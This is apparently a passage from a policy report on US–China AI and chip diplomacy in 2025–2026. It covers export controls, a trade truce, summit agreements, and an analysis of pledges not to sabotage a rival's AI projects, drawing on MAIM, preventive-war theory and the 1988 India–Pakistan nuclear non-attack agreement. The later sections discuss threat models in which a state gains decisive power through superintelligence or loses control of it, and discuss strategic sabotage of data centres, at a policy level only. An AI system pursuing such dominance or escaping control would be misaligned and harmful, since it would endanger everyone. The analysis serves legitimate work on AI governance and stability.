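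Each government had only suspended these measures and could bring them back if the other cheated, which made the truce easier to believe than a friendly statement. But the suspensions applied to particular measures, so both sides could still impose other restrictions.

The first big American decision on chips after the truce favoured China. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. By the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Nvidia also gave US officials Chinese companies' comments on the conditions of sale.

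China then effectively blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies use domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A government might well do this if it doubted the supply would last. Many of the chips are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong and could still enter China.

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. A month later the Pentagon labelled several Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, and China then barred 46 American companies from government purchasing. It also banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), reports that the export ban also applies to anyone outside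 China who passes on Chinese-made goods.

According to the same article, Bessent said in a speech in New York the next day, 23 June, that the greatest risk in AI was China getting ahead, and that China was willing to discuss AI only because the US was leading. He also described himself as a key figure in American AI policy and the main official responsible for economic relations with China. The speech gave Chinese officials little reason to think that accepting limits on AI would earn them better access to chips.

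### Two accounts of the September summit

In his 24 September post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", Trump also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A week earlier he had said the US could already regulate and prosecute AI companies, as Business Standard noted, so he was almost certainly writing about rules for companies, not chip exports.

The two governments published separate accounts of the summit on 26 September. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet in November. The White House described the same two arrangements but called the technology "SI", and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*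 (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "AI" throughout.

The American account included a complaint about Chinese export controls. It said the two sides were working on US concerns about rare earths so that shipments would "return to appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CBS News reports no similar American commitment on chips.

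The incident channel could eventually carry a different kind of assurance, that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other of this if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive infrastructure. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

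Trump also told reporters on 26 September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to "integrate" American and Chinese AI work, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more.

His administration's next steps were consistent with this. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and it sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory on 21 October and urged the US to carry out the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was treating the summit as a commitment to restraint, though neither leader had publicly made one.

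### A speech, a rule and a threat

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the AI dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

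Six days later the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed it to write. Bessent had promised only to cooperate on safety, so he did not break that promise. But the Chinese officials who were to discuss AI safety with him now knew that he had also pushed for the new restrictions.

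The rule requires licences worldwide for large data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the requirement for these five countries if they report their shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence.

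Chinese AI companies could lose much of their computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Miller puts remote access slightly lower, at a fifth, but says it could have reached a third in 2027. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has said that training of its models will slow. Small laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they have no other large business to pay for delays. Some companies may still be able to rent computing power abroad through middlemen.

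Events in Washington strongly influenced the rule's timing. Those events were unrelated to how powerful Chinese AI models were or how safely Chinese laboratories developed them, so a Chinese promise to respect a limit on AI would probably not have prevented the rule.

On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the US rule departed from the leaders' consensus. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry said the rule contradicted the two sides' understandings and called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of US law outside US territory (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

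Neither ministry named an American promise that the rule had broken. According to Chinese accounts cited by CNA, the leaders had agreed in September that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any complaint. Trump may have promised more in private, or China may have interpreted a vague agreement to suit itself.

The Commerce Ministry's threat is conditional, so it implies that China will hold back if the US does. But the ministry did not say what the US would have to do. It may have wanted Washington to withdraw the rule, approve most licences under it, or add no further controls. It also did not name a countermeasure. Such a vague threat lets Beijing wait without obviously backing down, but American officials cannot tell what concession would be enough.

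### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked on 16 November about his administration's divisions over China, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He was apparently being tactful before a visit, and he did not say the restraint would continue afterwards.

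Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account, and Xi said that disagreements they could not yet settle should not be allowed to escalate. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If that was an assurance, it did not cover what either country would do under other leaders.

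They also discussed human control of AI. According to China, Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's account, on television on 20 November, was about military decisions and narrowed as he spoke. He began with "any military decisions that SI makes" and ended by saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. An AI system that picks targets within an operation a general has already ordered might violate the first version but not the second.

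Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent did not present it as a limit on competition. In the same interview, he said American access restrictions were tightening and that "the remote access has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulations for safety and would work on them together, CNA reports. But he has not defined the "minimal" guardrails he would accept, so there is no agreed limit on AI development on which either government could base a conditional pledge.

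In the Fox interview he also suggested that the US might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This was the closest he came to a promise about chips, but it depended on their age, not on anything China might do. The decision could easily fall to his successor.

### Since the summit

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It had already extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls until 10 January. The wider trade truce expires that same day, after Trump and Xi agreed in September to extend it by two months. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 36% of its mined antimony, so a renewed ban would hurt the US considerably.

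China still requires exporters to obtain licences for these minerals and still bars them from selling dual-use goods to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stressed that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed specifically at the US and had not dismantled its export controls.

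The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of 20% for China. The tariffs would apply to other countries too, so they were probably not a response to China's decision. On 26 November, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures" and asked the US to return to talks.

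Trump also helped Huang get his job back at Nvidia on 23 November, which may have encouraged Beijing to think that Trump would resist stricter controls. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for tighter limits on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site. His testimony will probably add to the pressure for tighter limits.

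It is unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue planned for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

### Why Beijing held back

China has not officially explained why it threatened countermeasures on 17 November and then extended the minerals suspension a week later. Analysts have offered several explanations, but these are informed guesses about a secretive government.

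Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within Trump's administration and so want to keep Trump on their side. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on officials who want a harder line. James Chen, who teaches diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, thinks China has prepared for the worst but would rather wait for Washington's next move.

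Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, called the minerals extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Glaser offers a more modest explanation, noting that the extension lasts only two months and expires at about the same time as the tariff truce.

China may also lose little by waiting. If the 90 days run from 19 November, data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. China's two suspensions expire before then, on 10 and 27 January, so Beijing can decide whether to renew them before the rule fully affects those data centres.

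Analysts also disagree about what would make China retaliate. Lee believes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, would cross a "pretty big red line". The Chinese statements on the November rule did not set such a line, so an American official who relied on Lee's judgement would be relying on an analyst's prediction rather than a Chinese commitment.

### What each statement commits its author to

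| Statement | What it covers | Whom it binds | What breaking it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden officials on "tailored" controls | The purpose of the controls | At most, that administration | Some credibility, but no agreed line shows when they have broken it |
| Truce suspensions, 2025–2027 | Named tariffs and export controls | Both governments, until set dates | The other side can restore its own measures |
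| Trump's "exactly where it is" | Probably rules for AI companies | Trump, for as long as he chooses | Very little |
| September agreement on AI talks | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Loss of a way to prevent misunderstandings |
| Bessent's November speech | Cooperation on testing and alerts | The officials running the talks | Chinese officials might stop sharing information |
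| China's threat of countermeasures | American curbs on remote access | China's government, loosely | Less belief in its next threat |
| Shenzhen agreement on human control | At least major military operations | Both leaders, by Bessent's account | Possibly nothing, since a breach might stay secret |
| Trump on Blackwell chips | Future sales of one type of chip | Trump, until January 2029 | Disappointed chipmakers and Chinese buyers |

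Only the truce suspensions both specify what they cover and carry a clear penalty. They are also the only statements here that required a government to halt something it had already announced or begun. In the others, officials described their intentions, agreed to talk or threatened to act.

The suspensions lapse automatically, which is a weakness the table does not capture. A leader who let them expire would face less criticism at home than one who withdrew from an agreement, and could blame the other side for offering too little in return.

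### Two ways to read the record

The truce suggests that the two governments can agree to mutual restraint. Both shelved measures that would have hurt the other. China kept its suspensions for a year and then renewed them, even after the US had cut into one of China's main sources of computing power. Each government knew what it stood to gain and lose. According to The Straits Times, Chinese export controls had helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, so American officials had good reason to believe that China would use them again.

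On this reading, a promise about AI does not need much trust if each side has something the other wants. For example, the US might promise to license a certain amount of rented computing power as long as China kept supplying gallium. They would need to specify the goods, amounts and dates, as they did in the truce.

The opposite reading is that the new controls show such restraint is unreliable. During the truce, the Pentagon labelled Chinese companies, Beijing blacklisted American ones, and Washington banned Chinese AI from its civilian agencies and then restricted remote access three days before a summit. Each government left the suspended measures alone but found other ways to put pressure on its rival, so the continued suspension of the rule on subsidiaries would do little to reassure a Chinese company that had lost its rented chips.

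The record supports this second reading better as advice to planners than as a charge of bad faith. The US had not publicly promised to leave remote access alone, so its November rule does not prove that it breaks specific promises, but the rule does suggest that Chinese officials should not count on any restraint Washington has not spelled out. American officials could draw the same conclusion about Beijing from China's June export bans, which hit two rare-earth producers while the broader rare-earth controls were on hold.

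The truce is also weak evidence about how a promise tied to limits on AI would work. Neither government asked the other to stop training a particular kind of model, and the US did not offer to lift its chip controls if China trained more cautiously. Minerals and chips are easier to bargain over because each side can count shipments and retaliate within weeks. A promise to accept a rival's more powerful AI could expose a government to much greater losses before it had time to respond.

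Trump and Xi have also put a lot of effort into their personal relationship, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint would last without either of them. Yang expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January. If both governments renew their suspensions that month, the case for trading restraint will be stronger, because they will have acted under more political pressure. If China lets its suspensions lapse, the reason it gives may finally show what it thinks Trump promised about chips.

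## Promises not to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly promised not to sabotage the other's AI projects. Such a promise would probably be easy to keep most of the time. But if its rival seemed about to gain a permanent lead, a government that had made the promise sincerely might decide that keeping it was too dangerous.

### Why a sincere government might break its word

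In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing beforehand to something like its likely result. One of his answers was the commitment problem that shifting power creates. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer its rival good terms today, but no court will enforce them once it can demand more, so the rival may attack while it still can.

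In his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell stressed the speed of the shift in power. A rising state can offer its rival concessions to prevent an attack, but it can hand over only so much at one time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, and that the declining state could expect to get 50 by fighting now. If it waits a year, it will be able to secure only 20 of what remains. Even if the rising state gives up the whole 10 for this year, waiting is worth only 30, so the declining state fights. If it were declining more slowly and could still secure 45 next year, waiting could be worth as much as 55, and the two could make a deal.

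AI might shift power quickly enough to create the first situation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They think such a war is especially plausible if a country cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

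### A test of whether the promise will hold

A state that has promised not to sabotage its rival's AI can compare the danger of waiting with the danger of sabotage. Let *r* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead and exploits it, and *L* the state's loss if that happens. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, and *K* the expected harm to the state from sabotage, including retaliation and damage to its reputation. All four are the state's own estimates.

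- If it keeps the promise, it expects to lose *rL*.
- If it breaks the promise, it bears the cost *K* and still faces the original danger if the sabotage fails, so it expects to lose *K* + (1 − *s*)*rL*.

It does better by keeping the promise when the first loss is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

*s* × *r* × *L* < *K*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotage has an even chance of working, that a decisive Chinese lead would be a loss of 100 for the United States, and that carrying out sabotage would be a loss of 8. If American officials put *r* at 0.1, sabotage would reduce their expected loss from a Chinese lead by 5, which is less than 8, so they keep the promise. If they put *r* at 0.3, it would reduce that loss by 15, so they break it. The tipping point is an *r* of 0.16, so equally honest officials could keep or break the promise depending on their estimate of *r*.

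| Situation | *s* | *r* | *L* | *K* | *s* × *r* × *L* | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead is unlikely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 5 | Kept |
| A decisive lead is fairly likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 8 | 15 | Broken |
| The same, but the rival has protected its project | 0.25 | 0.3 | 100 | 8 | 7.5 | Kept |
| A lead is fairly likely but would matter less | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 8 | 6 | Kept |
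| A lead is unlikely, but an attack could stay secret | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 4 | 5 | Broken |

The third row suggests that a rival receiving a promise can make it more believable by protecting itself. The last row is less comforting, because threats of retaliation may do little to stop a state that expects to keep its attack secret, as Karl Mueller warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. He thinks better tools for tracing attacks are clearly worth having because they raise *K* without threatening anyone.

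The fourth row depends on what leaders believe about AI, rightly or wrongly. Fearon, writing in the same collection, argues that AGI would give a country only limited leverage over states with nuclear weapons, because it would not make invading them safe. If Chinese and American leaders agreed with him, each would have less reason to attack the other's AI projects. Mueller advises the US, as the leader in the race, not to oversell how much AGI could add to its military power. He admits that the government has little control over this, because AI companies can attract investors by making bold claims.

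The test leaves out timing. The chance of a decisive lead may stay low for years and then rise quickly, so a ten-year promise could be reliable for nine years and fail in the tenth. A state may also act early if it expects sabotage to get harder, for instance because its rival has started moving chips underground. The test also treats sabotage as either a complete success or a complete failure. If an attack would only delay the rival by six months, the state gains less from it and has more reason to keep its promise.

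### One promise depends on another

The probability *r* is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead multiplied by the chance that it will exploit that lead. Suppose Chinese officials think the US has a 60% chance of gaining such a lead and a 50% chance of exploiting it if it does. Then *r* is 0.3, and with the other numbers unchanged they would break a promise not to attack. They would keep it only if they put the chance of exploitation below about 27%. A Chinese promise not to attack American data centres would therefore depend on whether Beijing believed an American promise not to use superior AI against China.

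That second promise is much harder to make believable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence, and that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use it only for peaceful purposes. Mueller's account of reassurance helps explain why. On his account, a state can reassure a rival by staying open to punishment for its future conduct, but only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm. A country whose AI protected it from retaliation could break its promise without risk.

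The leading country would have to act before it won. Mueller suggests joint projects and technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, or openness about AI development to calm fears of American domination. He thinks even a multinational project that excluded China might help, if Beijing believed that America's allies would restrain it. But sharing technology or information could also make an attack easier. Barnett and Scher leave open, as a research question, what mechanisms for credible non-aggression or sharing AI's benefits might move countries from threats of sabotage to an agreement.

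The other way to lower *r* is to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. A conditional pledge can help because if the rival stays below a limit that rules out such a lead, the state that made the pledge has little reason to break it. A blanket pledge is harder to believe because it gives the rival no reason to respect a limit, and the state would have to keep it even when the rival is about to win.

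Some promises not to sabotage a rival may be easy to keep. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. If so, China would want to spy on American labs, and sabotaging them would be counterproductive. An outsider could not easily tell such a rival from one that was quietly preparing an attack.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

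Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 on the assumption that states will not sit still while a rival pulls decisively ahead. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, the argument has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
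2. Other states could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully.
3. They would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage its project before it was finished.
4. They could do so, because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
5. A state that expects this will hold back from a bid for dominance, or will negotiate.

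Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the fifth step requires the leading state to prefer slower AI development to a possible war. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, the sabotage would come before the feared harm. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack.

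The main threshold Hendrycks and Khoja suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors with almost no human involvement. A state that stays below it receives an implied promise that others will leave its AI projects alone. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the original proposal asked governments to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would attack a data centre that merely serves consumers. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend talks about thresholds, checks on what each side is doing, and an escalation ladder (a series of increasingly severe steps that give a rival time to back down).

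This is a coercive assurance, but under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think a rival that protected its projects anyway, and refused to negotiate or open them up, would confirm its hostile intentions. A state below the threshold would therefore have to trust the promise of restraint while staying vulnerable to attack if the promise were broken. This keeps *s* high in the test above, which strengthens the threat and weakens the promise.

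Laboratories would have to keep their security within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher note that it would have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see what the laboratories were doing and interfere. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate.

### Can anyone see the threshold?

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that states will not ignore a rival's race to superintelligence but doubts that a threat of sabotage can control it. The threat needs a threshold that triggers sabotage. A state must be able to see when its rival crosses that threshold, and crossing it must be a necessary step towards the feared result. The essay argues that fully automated AI research is a poor threshold because by then the rival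 may be only a short step from a decisive advantage. Automation also increases gradually, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

An earlier threshold based on what models can do would not solve the problem either. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a model that is better at AI research, whether or not it wanted one. Developers cannot reliably predict their own models' abilities, which may improve further after training, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to make these judgements from a distance.

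Such mistakes matter for the promise as well as the threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 200 Chinese AI projects are over the threshold, and that American analysts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the projects that comply. They would flag 9 projects over the threshold and 19 that comply. If the US attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be projects that had complied.

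AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and American officials mistake this for preparation for superintelligence. A government that counted only chips and data centres could also make the opposite mistake and miss a breakthrough based on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had taken far less money and equipment to develop than leading American ones, which surprised officials who had served under both Biden and Trump.

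Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that the US might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Governments could make their thresholds clearer through regular talks, and if talks failed, a rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

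This answers the objection to the threat better than it answers the objection to the promise. A government can avoid American retaliation by leaving the power grid alone, but to develop AI safely below the threshold, it has to know how much automation is too much. The promise would give it little assurance if it learned the limit only when its laboratory was attacked.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Crossing that line would be easier to detect, and a complying state could be more confident that it was safe. But the rule would also prohibit a lot of useful AI and still miss the kind of progress that made DeepSeek a surprise.

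### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could rely on sabotage, because a rival could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI's essay also predicts delays at most. It reports that in two tabletop exercises simulating an AI race, participants playing the US and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both projects slowed down, but the author had not seen sabotage stop a project. A few games are weak evidence about real intelligence agencies, though they suggest that "malfunction" may be too strong a word for the effect of sabotage.

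Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a further problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid an attack loses what the attack would have destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

This objection is strongest against a demand to stop AI development altogether. If a state can run profitable AI projects below the threshold, it has something to lose by crossing the threshold, as long as it believes that others will leave those projects alone. The threat therefore depends on an implied promise to spare them. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on other benefits of threatening sabotage. They argue that even a determined rival might choose safer methods if others threatened to sabotage the riskiest ones, and that it would have to divert money from research to protection.

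Wildeford and Delaney also question whether governments would dare to attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer to accept an American lead. In the test, *K* would then be very large. This would weaken MAIM, which needs a believable threat, but it would make a Chinese promise not to attack easier to believe, even without a treaty.

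### Would one lead decide everything?

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. AI may improve without a sudden jump, China could steal an American model, and nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to strike back. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States, although Trump has since claimed a longer American lead.

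In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM replied that a gap in time is different from a gap in ability. If AI research sped up greatly, a few months could be enough for one country to become far more capable. On this view, stealing a model would be a kind of sabotage because it would reduce the leader's advantage.

The value of a promise not to attack depends on which side of this argument is right, and nobody can settle that yet. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, *r* and *L* are modest, and governments could probably keep the promise. But both numbers could rise sharply within months if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, and governments would then be under the most pressure to break the promise just when doing so could start a war.

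### Threats of sabotage or mutual restraint

The three RAND researchers also thought MAIM would be unstable. They wrote that each country would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how this might develop. If the US thinks China is about to attack out of fear of an American breakthrough, the US has a reason to attack first. China knows this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner.

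Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without agreed warnings and thresholds, frightened states would be more likely to attack early or by mistake. They also think countries would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect cheating and stop it, so a threat of sabotage could lead to cooperation.

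Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the US and China begin by formally promising not to use attacks to stop each other's AI development from advancing. He calls this a mirror image of MAIM. The US would adopt the commitment as official doctrine and be open about its military posture.

Mazarr thinks promises would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little. He would add better intelligence and enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes spreading out AI facilities, protecting them and preparing society for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

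Under the test, these measures could support the promise. Resilience lowers *s* because it makes an attack less likely to succeed. Keeping pace lowers *r* because neither side expects the other to gain a decisive lead. Governments would find it hard to follow both MAIM and Mazarr, since MAIM depends on countries leaving their projects exposed so that threats work, while Mazarr would protect those projects to make threats pointless.

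Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually, with big gains in some fields and small ones in others. He concedes that a single, obvious threshold could change leaders' calculations. His pledge is also a blanket one, so it would not give either government a reason to accept a limit on AI. It suits countries that mainly want to avoid a war over AI much better than it suits those that want to stop a dangerous project.

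The two sides disagree less about promises than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja reject a promise not to exploit superintelligence, because nobody could punish the winner for breaking it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) still depends on governments believing a promise not to sabotage permitted projects. That promise is easier to enforce because the victim could still retaliate.

### The India–Pakistan agreement of 1988

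India and Pakistan, though hostile to each other, have kept a promise like Mazarr's for more than 30 years. They agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and the agreement came into force in January 1991. Pakistani leaders had feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

The agreement between India and Pakistan is about a page long. Neither country may undertake, encourage or indirectly take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. On 1 January each year the two governments tell each other the latitude and longitude of their installations, and they are supposed to report any changes. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections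 or penalties, and it doesn't limit nuclear weapons. The English text prevails if the Hindi and Urdu versions differ, which avoids the kind of translation problem that affected the Budapest Memorandum.

India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 1992 and have done so every year since. They made their 35th exchange on 1 January 2026. The exchanges continued after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and after they carried out air and missile strikes on each other in May 2025. Neither is known to have attacked the other's nuclear installations.

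During the fighting in 2025, reports spread online that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area analysts have long linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. The two countries' lists of nuclear sites are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had declared a site there.

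It is hard to know how much of this restraint the agreement caused. Once both countries could build nuclear weapons, bombing one plant would not have disarmed either of them, and it could have spread radiation across their shared region or provoked an attack on the attacker's own plants. In the test's terms, *s* × *r* × *L* was probably small and *K* very large. The agreement may have helped mainly by assuring each government that the other had also concluded an attack was not worth the risk.

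### Why the lists help, and what they give away

A list makes it harder to explain away an attack. If India bombed a site whose coordinates Pakistan had supplied, it could not plausibly claim to have mistaken the site for an ordinary factory. Military planners can also use the list to avoid those sites when they choose targets nearby. The yearly exchange lets both governments confirm that the promise still stands, even when they are barely speaking.

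But a government that receives a list of sites not to attack can use it to choose targets if it breaks the agreement, or to direct its spies. India and Pakistan limit this danger by exchanging only the sites' locations, without describing what happens inside. Each can also leave sites off its list, and after the first exchange, each reportedly suspected the other of omitting an enrichment site.

The agreement protects "any" nuclear installation in the other country, so a secret plant is arguably covered too. But an attacker could say it did not know what the building was. A government that hides a site therefore loses some of the promise's protection. If its rival finds the site anyway, the failure to disclose it may look like proof of bad faith.

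### What would carry over to data centres

Listing the largest data centres would reveal little, because their size and demand for electricity already make them conspicuous. But a government that relied on smaller or hidden sites to survive an attack would be reluctant to name them, and a rival might suspect any site missing from the list. The US and China could start by listing the largest sites and promise not to treat leaving a building off the list as a breach.

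A data centre agreement could also adapt the broad ban on "any action" that causes damage, so that it covers covert sabotage as well as missiles. Because sabotage can pass for an accident, each government would probably need a way to ask the other about suspicious failures, and enough forensic skill to judge the answers.

An attack on a nuclear plant could poison people for miles around, which gives even an enemy a reason to hold back. That reason doesn't apply to data centres, which have no radioactive fuel to release. According to AI Frontiers, the original MAIM proposal recommended building data centres in remote areas so that a state could attack them without killing civilians. Remote siting is humane, but it lowers *K* and makes a promise not to attack slightly easier to break.

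The greatest difference between nuclear plants and AI data centres is that a single data centre could change the balance of power. India and Pakistan could leave each other's nuclear plants alone because no single plant was likely to end their rivalry. If American officials came to believe that a listed data centre in China was a few months from producing superintelligence, they might attack or sabotage it despite the listing. An agreement that also limited the AI trained at listed sites could ease that fear, but it would require inspections, which the India-Pakistan agreement does not.

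The two governments would also need to exchange lists more than once a year. A nuclear reactor takes years to build, but a company can install new chips in an existing building much faster, so large changes might have to be reported every month. The lists would include property owned by private companies, which may not want a foreign government to know where they are expanding. The governments would also have to decide how to treat a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a local firm, contains American chips and serves Chinese customers. India and Pakistan promised to spare only installations "in the other country", so the same wording would leave such a site unprotected.

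## When pledges of restraint support arms control

India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear plants without limiting the weapons either could build. If the United States and China wanted to limit AI as well, they would have to decide whether a promise of restraint would support the limit or undermine it. Those who favour strict enforcement and those who favour conciliation give opposite answers, and both can cite cases from arms control.

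### Two opposed arguments

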